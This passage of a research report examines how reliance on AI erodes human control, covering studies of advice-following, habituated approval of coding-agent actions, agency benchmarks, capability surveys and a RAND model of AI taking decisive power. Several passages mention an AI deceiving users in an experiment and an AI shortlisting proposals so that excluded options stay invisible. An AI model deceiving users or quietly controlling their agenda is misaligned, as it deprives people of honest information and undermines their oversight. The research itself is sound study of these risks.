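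In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people overruled 42.3 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent for people without payment or feedback. So some people who accepted wrong answers could have caught them with more reason to try.

In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could always decline to answer, but they almost never did once they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overruled it more.

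People resist AI advice much more when they have already formed a view. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted their initial judgement, people switched to its answer 34 percent of the time if the AI was right and 20 percent if it was wrong.

| | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice |
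|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 93% | 20% |
| Shaw and Nave, with payment and feedback | 92% | 42% |
| Berger and colleagues, where the AI contradicted the person | 34% | 80% |

These rates are not directly comparable, because people who ask a chatbot for help often have no answer of their own. Berger and colleagues recorded people's initial judgements, so their data can separate reliance on the AI from agreement with it. People switched to the AI's answer in about 29 percent of disagreements, or about a tenth of all cases. They had agreed with it from the start in about two-thirds of cases, so their final decisions matched the AI's roughly three-quarters of the time. An auditor who had only the final decisions would greatly overestimate reliance.

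The same problem affects reports from everyday life. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75 percent said they had followed its advice, which did not improve their well-being. Some of them would presumably have done the same without the advice.

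Overruling advice is not always a good sign either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), overruling the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Changing how the AI presented its advice made people agree with it more often, but no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed 77.4 percent of correct advice, up from 67.8 percent, and overruled 35.4 percent of wrong advice, down from 43.8 percent.

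Some people use AI advice well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The AI misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and they missed 3.9 percent of the chances to benefit from its help. But when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, they missed 64.5 percent of the chances to correct it.

### Approvals, review time and delegation

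When an AI agent acts for someone, that person's control may consist of approving what it does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 percent of its requests for permission to act but rejected 39 percent of its plans. The high approval rate is not alarming by itself, since most requests were probably harmless.

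Anthropic tested whether people check commands before approving them. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and the company was using the results to justify replacing these approvals with an automated check. Even so, the low rate is good evidence that an approval button can remain available long after people stop using it to exercise control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that asking people to verify too many steps can lead them to approve without checking.

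Approval rates can also rise over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period.

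Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if the agents' code were improving, which the study did not measure. Planting similar defects early and late in a reviewer's experience would help distinguish the two explanations.

Review time was a misleading measure of attention here. The median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of this was probably waiting. An auditor should measure from when the reviewer opens the code.

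Another measure is the share of decisions or tasks that people hand over to AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that their use of AI for complex problems rose by 42.6 percent in relative terms. In the last wave, they consulted AI on 63.6 percent of the hardest problems but solved 47.8 percent of them. This does not mean that AI made them worse at solving problems, since people ask for help when a problem is hard.

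People can delegate more to an AI while supervising the important parts of its work more closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Counting only delegated steps would miss these interruptions and show only a loss of human control.

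### Testing whether assistants support agency

Auditors can also test the assistant itself. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency, which they define as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through action.

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. The researchers then selected 500 varied messages from the best. Another model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault on a list, with a minimum score of 0. For example, if a student asked for guidance without the answer, a reply lost 7 points for giving the full solution and another 4 for asking no guiding questions. The researchers averaged the scores and converted them to percentages.

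| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or an adviser such as an accountant | 33.0% |
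| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 percent. Newer models did not consistently score higher. On maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 percent and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 percent. Developers have since replaced all these models.

The results depend on AI models at every stage, from writing the messages to grading the replies. When three other models graded most of the same replies, their agreement with o3 and with one another was between 0.72 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. The researchers also had 468 people grade 900 replies. Agreement between o3 and the average human grade was 0.58, compared with only 0.32 between a typical person and the average of the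 others. So o3 was closer to the consensus than most individuals were, but people disagreed too much to provide a firm standard.

The benchmark covers single replies to imaginary users, so it cannot measure how much anyone relies on an assistant. In Oberman's model, it would give evidence about η, which is how strongly messages build reliance, but not about ε. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a target and acknowledge that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores. An assistant loses points for making an important decision even when the user has asked it to.

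### Handing over decisions on purpose

People often delegate because they have more useful things to do than check the results. Someone who verified every turn a navigation app suggested would gain little from using it.

Delegating work is also different from giving up authority. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people distinguished how much work an AI should do from who should make the consequential decisions. They also wanted to keep taking part in some activities for their own sake. Someone who lets an agent book flights but sets the budget and approves the itinerary has delegated most of the steps without giving up much control.

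Sometimes people want to lose the ability to overrule an assistant. Ines could tell her accounting assistant to refuse any withdrawal from her tax savings before January, even if she asks urgently in November. The classic example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested demand for this kind of restriction. A bank in the Philippines offered some customers an account that locked their money until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28 percent of these customers opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

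The account removed an option and helped people reach a goal they had struggled to reach with that option available. Oberman's guarantee would not capture this benefit, because it rests on the assumption that people left alone always make their own best choices. Self-binding is therefore a good reason not to treat every unused or surrendered option as disempowerment, but it is a much weaker defence of reliance that grew without anyone deciding on it.

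### Telling chosen delegation from lost control

A person can have the final say over a decision and still have little control over it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and proposes the options. A manager who signs whatever an AI drafts has formal authority but little real authority. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) also treats control as more than the final choice, and includes the ability to revise an earlier instruction.

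An auditor can first ask whether users started the delegation themselves. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they had. But people may not know how much they have delegated. According to Anthropic, nearly half of those using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. An auditor could ask users what their rules allow to find out whether they had chosen to delegate that much.

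Whether people take back control when they have reason to is more informative than how often they approve what an assistant does. Suppose Ines and Tomas each approve 98 percent of their assistant's entries, and an auditor plants 20 serious errors. If Ines catches 17 and Tomas catches 2, Ines has much more control than Tomas despite their identical approval rates. The share of bad advice someone accepts is also a better basis for estimating their guaranteed value than the share of all advice they accept, because someone who delegates deliberately may follow nearly all advice while it is good and stop when it is not.

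People respond to AI errors, but often weakly. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), the share of people who asked an AI about a short video and then checked its answer against the video rose from 7.9 to 15.7 percent when the AI began to deceive them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate, but changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Someone who delegated to a good system may therefore keep doing so for some time after it gets worse.

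If Tomas misses the planted errors, the auditor could offer him money for each one he finds. If he then finds most of them, he still has the skill but had stopped using it. If he still finds few, he may have lost the skill, and telling him to be more careful will not help. The auditor should also give both users a withdrawal test, since someone who can spot a mistake may not be able to do the work.

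Self-binding needs a different test, because the person has deliberately made it hard to take back control. For Ines's savings rule, an auditor could check whether she set the terms herself, had a workable alternative at the time and knows when the rule ends. In January, when she can withdraw the money again, she can decide whether to renew the rule. If she renews it when she could still manage her savings without it, that is good evidence that she wants the restriction.

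## Capability surveys in welfare measurement

Withdrawal tests and planted errors reveal a lot about one person, but they take hours, and nobody could run them on a whole population. Welfare economists have long used surveys, which are quicker, to ask people what they are able to do.

Capability surveys draw on Amartya Sen's distinction between functionings and capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a functioning they could achieve if they chose. Sen's standard example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both eat too little, and a doctor might record the same weight for each. Al-Janabi (2017) points out in *Do capability and functioning differ?* that most people would still say the fasting person is better off, because that person could eat.

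Sen calls the full range of lives open to someone their capability set. Each item in the set is a combination of functionings, because a person may be able to work full-time or look after a sick parent, but not both.

Measurement is difficult because only the chosen combination is visible. Foster imagines a graduate called Jill who becomes a teacher after her society has ruled out engineering, the job she wanted, as unsuitable for women. She would have the same job title if she had chosen teaching from hundreds of occupations.

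Most early studies used functionings as stand-ins for capabilities. This works well for things that almost everyone wants. If a village has no clean water, it is safe to assume that nobody chose that. It works badly where people's aims differ, since it would count someone who chooses to fast as deprived. Researchers can occasionally calculate a capability set instead. Fayard and colleagues suggest one for transport, containing everything a person could reach within a given travel budget. Nobody has a model for calculating this in most areas of life, so researchers have to ask people what they are able to do.

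### Which capabilities belong on the list?

Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets her as allowing additions to the list but no removals, because a life lacking even one of the ten would fall short of human dignity.

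Sen refuses to give a fixed list of capabilities. He thinks the right ones depend on the purpose of the assessment, and that the people concerned should choose them through public discussion.

A fixed list like Nussbaum's is useful for tracking disempowerment because a company can't drop the items its product weakens. But the list's headings are so broad that whoever writes the survey questions still decides most of what is measured. "Control over one's environment" could cover voting, owning land or exporting one's accounts. Sen's approach would let users of an accounting assistant decide for themselves that export matters, but if they have got used to doing without it, they may never think to mention it.

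### Anand's questionnaires

The economist Paul Anand and colleagues turned Nussbaum's list into a survey of British adults, which they reported in *The Development of Capability Indicators* (2009). The survey had more than 60 indicators. Some questions were about limits on what people could do, such as whether their health restricted their daily activities compared with others their age, or how safe they felt walking alone near home.

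Other questions recorded functionings. Al-Janabi notes that the researchers took having been assaulted as evidence about the capability to avoid bodily harm, and using one's imagination as evidence about the capability for reasoning. The assault question could easily mislead, because someone who never goes out after dark for fear of attack may never have been assaulted.

Anand and colleagues found that indicators from many areas of life were correlated with life satisfaction. This is decent evidence that the questions cover things people care about, but it can't show that they detect losses people have stopped minding. Health researchers later cut the questionnaire to 18 items for use in trials.

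### ICECAP-A

The best-tested capability questionnaire is probably ICECAP-A, which has five questions and was designed by health economists for evaluating health and social care. According to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, the developers interviewed 36 people about what mattered in their lives, identified five attributes, and then interviewed another 18 to get the wording right.

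For each attribute, respondents choose one of four statements. For autonomy, these range from "I am able to be completely independent" to "I am unable to be at all independent". The table lists the points for each answer.

| Attribute | What the person is able to have or do | Lowest answer | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Feel settled and secure | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
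| Attachment | Have love, friendship and support | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Autonomy | Be independent | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achievement | Achieve and progress | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Enjoyment | Have enjoyment and pleasure | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

The points add up to 0 for someone who gives the lowest answer every time and 1 for someone who gives the highest. They come from *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013), which used a method called best–worst scaling. In the study, 413 British adults saw a series of imaginary lives, each with one level of every attribute. One life might combine a great deal of achievement with very little love and friendship. For each life, they picked the best and worst things about it. A statistical model then estimated how much people valued each level from how often they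 picked it as best or worst.

The gaps between levels are mostly larger at the bottom of the scale. Going from independence in a few things to independence in nothing lowers the score by 0.077 points, while going from complete independence to independence in many things lowers it by 0.032. So if Tomas, who has forgotten how to keep his own books, dropped one level on autonomy, his score would barely change, and it wouldn't change at all if he didn't think of bookkeeping when he answered.

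The weights also reflect what people want. Flynn and colleagues found that lonelier respondents put less weight on attachment and more on stability and autonomy. The data can't show whether lonely people had stopped valuing company or whether people who valued it less had ended up alone. ICECAP-A applies the same average weights to everyone, so one person's adaptation hardly affects their score, but adaptation across a whole population would eventually change the weights.

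Comparisons between countries also need care. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* used a Chinese version that replaces love and friendship with "kindness", and scored it with the British weights because no Chinese weights existed.

### Do the answers measure freedom?

Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, tested the questionnaire on 418 British adults. They wrote down 97 predictions in advance, for example that people with jobs would report more capability for achievement, and 67 were correct. A measure of happiness or health might pass many of the same tests, so the researchers also compared three statements about freedom with ICECAP-A scores, a standard health questionnaire and a question about happiness. The table gives the strength of each correlation.

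| Statement | ICECAP-A | Health | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life is full of opportunities | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| What happens to me is out of my control | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| I can do the things in life I want to do | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

ICECAP-A did better in every comparison, but mostly by a small margin, and only the difference between 0.54 and 0.30 was statistically significant. The statements are also opinions, so the result shows that people who report more capability feel freer, but it doesn't show that they are freer.

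It is also unclear how well people separate what they can do from what they do. Al-Janabi gave 943 people in the UK a version of ICECAP-A that asked for both. The two answers were identical in 86 percent of pairs. Capability was higher in 12 percent, and in 2 percent people reported doing more than they were able to do, which is impossible. About a third of respondents reported a gap in at least one area, most often in achievement.

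Some of these people presumably didn't want to do more, while others may have felt held back. The survey didn't distinguish between them. People with degrees reported about the same functionings as everyone else but higher capabilities. They may really have had more choices, or they may have been better at telling the two questions apart. The questions also appeared side by side, which probably encouraged people to look for a difference.

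### The Alkire–Foster method

Capability surveys produce several scores per person, and averaging them can hide a serious loss in one area behind a gain in another. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a counting method that avoids this. The United Nations Development Programme uses it for its global poverty index.

An analyst first sets a cut-off for each dimension and records whether each person falls below it. The analyst then adds up the weights of the dimensions in which a person falls short:

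cᵢ = w₁gᵢ₁ + w₂gᵢ₂ + … + w_d gᵢ_d

Here gᵢⱼ is 1 if person i falls short in dimension j and 0 otherwise, and the weights w add up to 1. A second cut-off, k, determines how much a person must lack before they count as deprived overall. The final score is

M₀ = H × A

where H is the share of people whose cᵢ is at least k, and A is the average cᵢ among those people.

Suppose an auditor applies this to four users of an accounting assistant, with equal weights. The figures are invented, and an asterisk marks each one below its cut-off.

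| | Rival services open to them | Planted errors caught, out of 20 | Score on bookkeeping test without AI | Days the service keeps old versions | Total, cᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 1 | 10 | 50% | 30 | |
| Ines | 3 | 17 | 80% | 90 | 0 |
| Omar | 1 | 12 | 70% | 7\* | 0.25 |
| Leila | 2 | 8\* | 45%\* | 60 | 0.5 |
| Tomas | 0\* | 2\* | 20%\* | 0\* | 1 |

The result depends heavily on k:

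| A person counts as disempowered if they fall short in at least | H | A | M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension (k = 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Two dimensions (k = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Three dimensions (k = 0.75) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The cut-offs for individual dimensions matter just as much. If the auditor lowers the pass mark for the bookkeeping test from 50 to 40 percent, Leila falls short in only one dimension. With k = 0.5 she no longer counts, and M₀ drops from 0.38 to 0.25 even though nobody has become more capable.

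M₀ is more informative than a simple headcount. If Leila's two rival services closed, the number of disempowered people would stay the same with k = 0.5, but M₀ would rise from 0.38 to 0.44. Analysts can also break the score down by dimension to see what people lack. Its main weakness is that it changes only when someone crosses a cut-off. Ines could fall from 80 to 51 percent on the bookkeeping test without changing the score.

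The method also can't derive capabilities from data on functionings. If the auditor recorded how often people did their own books instead of whether they could, a busy user who was able to do them would look the same as Tomas.

### The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index

The best-known use of this method to measure power within households is the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, which Alkire and colleagues launched in 2012 for development programmes. Interviewers separately question a woman and the main male decision-maker in her household. They ask, for example, how much input each has in decisions about crops, and how far each could make their own decisions if they wanted to. They also ask who could sell the family's assets, who controls the income, and whether the person feels comfortable speaking up in public about local projects.

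The original index has ten indicators in five domains: production, resources, income, leadership and time. Each domain carries a fifth of the weight. A woman counts as empowered if she reaches an adequate level on at least 80 percent of the weighted indicators. In the pilot in south-western Bangladesh, 61 percent of women did not, and these women fell short on an average of 41.6 percent of the weighted indicators. The score for the five domains was therefore 1 − 0.61 × 0.416 = 0.746. A second score, which compares each woman with the man in her household, was 0.899. The first score makes up 90 percent of the index and the second 10 percent, so the total was about 0.76.

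Control over income is the only indicator in its domain, so it carries exactly 20 percent of the weight. Under the 80 percent rule, a woman with no say over any of the household's money still counts as empowered if she does well on every other indicator.

The index depends less on opinion than ICECAP-A does, because it includes facts such as which assets a woman owns and how many hours she worked the day before. But hours worked are a functioning, and some women choose to work long days. The leisure indicator is a satisfaction rating, so a woman who has come to expect no free time could pass it. The developers dropped the questions on autonomy in farming from a shorter version, partly because respondents found them hard to understand.

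### Capability and life satisfaction in the same people

Collecting both capability scores and life satisfaction would add little if the two nearly always agreed. *Measuring the Wellbeing of Cancer Patients with Generic and Disease-Specific Instruments* describes a common satisfaction questionnaire, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, in which people rate statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". In several studies, people completed this scale alongside ICECAP-A or ICECAP-O, a version for older people.

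*Comparing the measurement properties of the ICECAP-A and ICECAP-O instruments* reports correlations with the scale of 0.45 for ICECAP-A and 0.47 for ICECAP-O among Hungarians aged 50 to 70. *Does the ICECAP-O cover the physical, mental and social functioning of older people* reports a correlation of 0.72 among 516 older people in the UK. A correlation of 0.45 means that the two scores share about a fifth of their variation, and 0.72 means that they share about half. The two versions gave similar results in Hungary, so the difference between the countries is probably due more to the people or the translation than to the choice of questionnaire.

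The British study also used the Barthel Index, which records how much help someone needs with basic tasks such as washing and dressing. Comparing the individual questions is more useful than comparing the totals.

| ICECAP-O question | Correlation with life satisfaction | Correlation with independence in basic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Security | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Role | 0.55 | 0.38 |
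| Enjoyment | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Control | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Overall score | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The overall score correlates much more strongly with satisfaction than with physical independence. Only the answers about control correlate equally with both. Al-Janabi and colleagues found something similar in their British sample, where being unhappy had a correlation of −0.48 with stability but only −0.20 with autonomy. An auditor looking for disempowerment should therefore report the control and autonomy answers separately, since high scores for friendship could offset a fall in them in the total.

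*A validation of the ICECAP-O in a population of post-hospitalized older people* in the Netherlands found that overall scores distinguished people who depended on others for everyday activities from those who did not. The scores correlated about as strongly with measures of health as with those of well-being, although the researchers had expected a stronger correlation with well-being.

### Disability and chronic illness

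Many disabled people rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54 percent of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. These ratings could reflect adaptation, but Elizabeth Barnes warns against assuming so, and these people's lives may simply be good.

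Capability questions can help separate these explanations. If a contented wheelchair user can work, travel and see friends, their contentment may need no special explanation. If they are contented but can't leave their building because the lift is broken, their satisfaction rating doesn't reflect that restriction. Flynn and colleagues similarly point out that giving someone a wheelchair doesn't improve their health, so a health score may show no benefit, while a capability score can reflect their greater independence.

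*The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* (Mitchell, Al-Janabi and colleagues, 2015) is the largest comparison across illnesses. It compared people who had one of seven conditions with healthy people, using a sample of 5,248 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. The table gives the differences for three of these conditions in standard deviations.

| Condition | Lower health | Lower capability |
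|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Arthritis | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| Hearing loss | 0.68 | 0.28 |

Arthritis and depression reduced health scores by about the same amount, but depression reduced capability more than twice as much as arthritis did. People with mild forms of the other six conditions reported roughly as much capability as healthy people, although their health scores were clearly lower.

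These results are hard to interpret. People with mild arthritis may still be able to do nearly everything they care about, or they may have lowered their expectations of what they should be able to do. Depression may reduce people's options, for instance by making it harder to work or keep friends, but it may also make them underestimate the options they still have. The researchers accept that mood may affect the answers. They compared capability with health, not life satisfaction, so the study can't show how often ill people are satisfied but unable to do much.

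### Do these surveys escape adaptation?

Asking people what they can do instead of how they feel partly avoids the problem of preferences adapting to circumstances. Someone who enjoys a quiet life can still report that they could have a busier one. But respondents have to judge this themselves, and their sense of what is possible also adapts to their circumstances.

The wording of a capability survey can make it harder to separate people's options from their satisfaction. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* records the top answer on attachment in ICECAP-O as "I can have all of the love and friendship that I want". Widows who have stopped hoping for company could truthfully choose it. ICECAP-A avoids this by offering "a lot of" love and friendship, though people may still differ over how much is a lot. *Braving the waves*, which used ICECAP-A in seven European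 countries while pandemic rules restricted what people could do, seems right to describe such questionnaires as "a class of subjective measures".

People may also not know what they are able to do. Tomas has never tried to leave his accounting service, so he might sincerely report that he could. Al-Janabi found that people in poor health were more likely than healthy people to say they could do more than they did, possibly because they remembered what they used to do. If so, memory can protect people against adaptation, but it can also lead them to claim abilities they no longer have.

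Researchers can partly correct for different standards by having everyone rate the same imaginary people. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues did this in 2004 with a question about how much say people had in government. People in China reported having more say than people in Mexico, even though Mexico had competitive elections. Respondents then rated several fictional citizens, including one with almost no influence, and many Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that citizen's. Once the researchers adjusted for how people used the scale, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

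A similar method might work for measuring disempowerment by AI. A survey could describe a person who can't check an AI assistant's figures or switch to a rival, ask respondents how independent that person is, and then ask how independent they are themselves. This would correct for respondents' low standards, but not for mistaken beliefs about their own situation.

To find out whether people can do what they say they can, researchers need to check some of the answers. Suppose 90 percent of an assistant's users say they could move their records to another provider. The researchers pick 100 of these users at random and ask them to do it, and 40 succeed. This suggests that about 36 percent of all users say they could move their records and actually can. Testing a sample costs far less than testing everyone, and a specific claim like this one is much easier to check than whether someone is "able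 to achieve and progress".

### Applying the approach to AI

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn Sen's idea into a formal test for AI systems. They write the life a person achieves as

b = f(x; s, c)

where b is a combination of functionings, x is the person's resources, s is the conditions of their society, c is their own characteristics, including skills, and f is the way they use what they have. The person's freedom, Q, is the set of every b they could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them.

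The formula helps sort the losses that can follow from relying on AI. When Tomas's provider leaves out the export feature, his resources, x, shrink. When he forgets how to keep books, c changes. If human bookkeepers go out of business because everyone uses AI, s changes, and he may have fewer choices even if he never used an assistant himself. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power also draws on Sen, but it puts everything on one scale, which London and Heidari avoid doing.

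London and Heidari set a minimum level for each of a person's basic capabilities, using Nussbaum's list. They call the part of Q that meets every minimum the person's real freedom, Q\*. Their first condition is that an AI system must not leave a person who had some real freedom with none:

if Q\* was not empty before the interaction, it must not be empty afterwards

A system could meet this condition while taking away almost every life someone might have chosen, as long as one decent life remained. London and Heidari keep the condition weak on purpose, because people often give up some options in return for something better. They add that an interaction that meets the condition can still be wrong if it restricts the plans a person has good reason to pursue.

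An evaluator applying that second protection has to know what the person values on reflection, not just what they want at the moment. London and Heidari consider it a breakdown of agency to make a momentous choice based on a passing desire. Sharma and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with Claude transcripts. London and Heidari say they don't intend developers to automate their criteria.

Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, propose something closer to a working tool, the Human Impact Scorecard. An evaluator picks the capabilities that matter in a particular field and chooses a metric for each. In one example, a hospital is choosing between two AI systems for detecting eye disease in diabetics. One misses more cases, and the other raises more false alarms. Accuracy figures alone don't show which is worse, so the evaluator would use the scorecard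 to compare how each kind of error affects patients' lives. This makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to decide how many needless appointments are acceptable to save one patient's sight.

Philosophers have also used the approach to limit what counts as a benefit. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) stresses Nussbaum's point that a capability is a freedom people "may or may not exercise". By that standard, an AI system that kept its users healthy by making every decision about their food and sleep would give them a functioning (health) but take away a capability, and a health survey would record only the improvement in health.

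The most detailed attempt to measure AI's effects this way is by Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. They studied how people look for information about sexual and reproductive health. They took Nussbaum's list of capabilities, left out play and other species, and worked out what the remaining eight involve in this field. Practical reason, for example, includes making informed decisions about contraception.

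Twelve people each researched one question, such as whether birth control causes depression. They spent up to ten minutes on each of three tools: Google Search, ChatGPT running GPT-4o mini, and Layla's Got You, an older chatbot that gives fixed replies to keywords. Participants shared their screens, summarised what they had learned and assessed each tool against the relevant capabilities. The researchers then coded the transcripts.

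The same feature often helped one person and hindered another. Google's list of sources let a non-binary participant choose websites that openly supported people like them, but another participant found reading so much text too much effort. ChatGPT's confident answers gave people something they could act on, but some saw no need to check them. One said, "because it's given to me so confidently, I do trust it". A participant with little experience of AI got sources from ChatGPT by asking for statistics, and still wanted to read them personally.

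An ordinary usability test would have counted the first person's trust as a success, and an average across users would have hidden the pattern. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for people in different circumstances.

The study had 12 participants, most of them highly educated, so it can't show how common any of these effects are, and the chatbot it tested is now old. The researchers judged whether a feature had expanded or limited someone's capability by interpreting participants' comments. A follow-up could test capability directly by having people use each tool for a few weeks, then giving them a new health question with a confident but wrong answer and recording who finds the mistake.

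## Who holds decisive power in collective decisions

Testing people one at a time can miss the loss of a power they have only as a group. Suppose 1,000,001 voters choose between two housing policies by majority, and each is equally likely to vote either way. Any one person's vote has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding the result. If an AI system takes over the decision, that chance falls to zero, and the voters as a group can no longer choose between the policies. But each voter's individual score hardly changes, so combining a million of these scores doesn't reveal the loss either.

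### Counting decisive coalitions

To detect losses like this, an analyst can look at which groups can settle a decision. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take this approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, a US research organisation. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement settles the outcome, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to settle the outcome.

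Three proposed metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and whether those members are people or AI systems. In a council committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows how that changes with the membership.

| Who decides, by majority | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All-human coalitions |
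|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| One AI system | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces people's collective power. One is human disenfranchisement, which leaves fewer people in decision-making roles. If the council automates part of the committee's work and abolishes two seats, two people can settle decisions that used to require three. An auditor who checked only for AI members would miss this change, because every minimal coalition would still be all human.

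Another pathway is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. If AI systems take over two of the five seats, the number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, but only one of the ten is all human. Six contain two people and one AI system, and three contain one person and both AI systems. The three people can outvote the AI systems only if they all agree. If an AI system takes over a third seat, the AI systems can win without any human support.

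Deciding who counts as human is harder than the table suggests. An AI system that votes according to Tomas's written instructions may give him more say than attending in person and following an assistant's advice would. In an early paper on such measures, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), Coleman warned that the power the rules give people is not a basis for predicting their behaviour. An auditor should therefore also test whether human members check what they approve.

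### When AI sets the agenda

The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which an AI system influences which options people consider. Suppose all five committee members are people, and they have to choose a library budget from 20 proposals. An AI system reads the proposals and forwards three to the committee. Any three members can still settle the vote, so there are still ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. But the committee can't adopt any of the other 17 proposals, even if all five members agree.

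An auditor could detect this agenda control by counting coalitions separately for each of the 20 proposals. The three on the shortlist would have ten each and the rest would have none. The auditor would need a record of the proposals the AI system left out. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people wouldn't know about the excluded options.

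Committees have always needed someone to sort proposals, and a human clerk can abuse the job too. The committee loses much less power if members can see the full list and any two of them can add a proposal to the shortlist.

### How many outcomes each member can bring about

Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, extend the plain count of options to group decisions. They hold everyone else's preferences fixed, vary one person's, and count the different outcomes that person could bring about. In a yes-or-no vote, the count is 2 for someone whose vote decides the result and 1 for someone whose vote makes no difference. If the other votes are uncertain, the expected count is

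expected freedom = 1 + probability of being decisive

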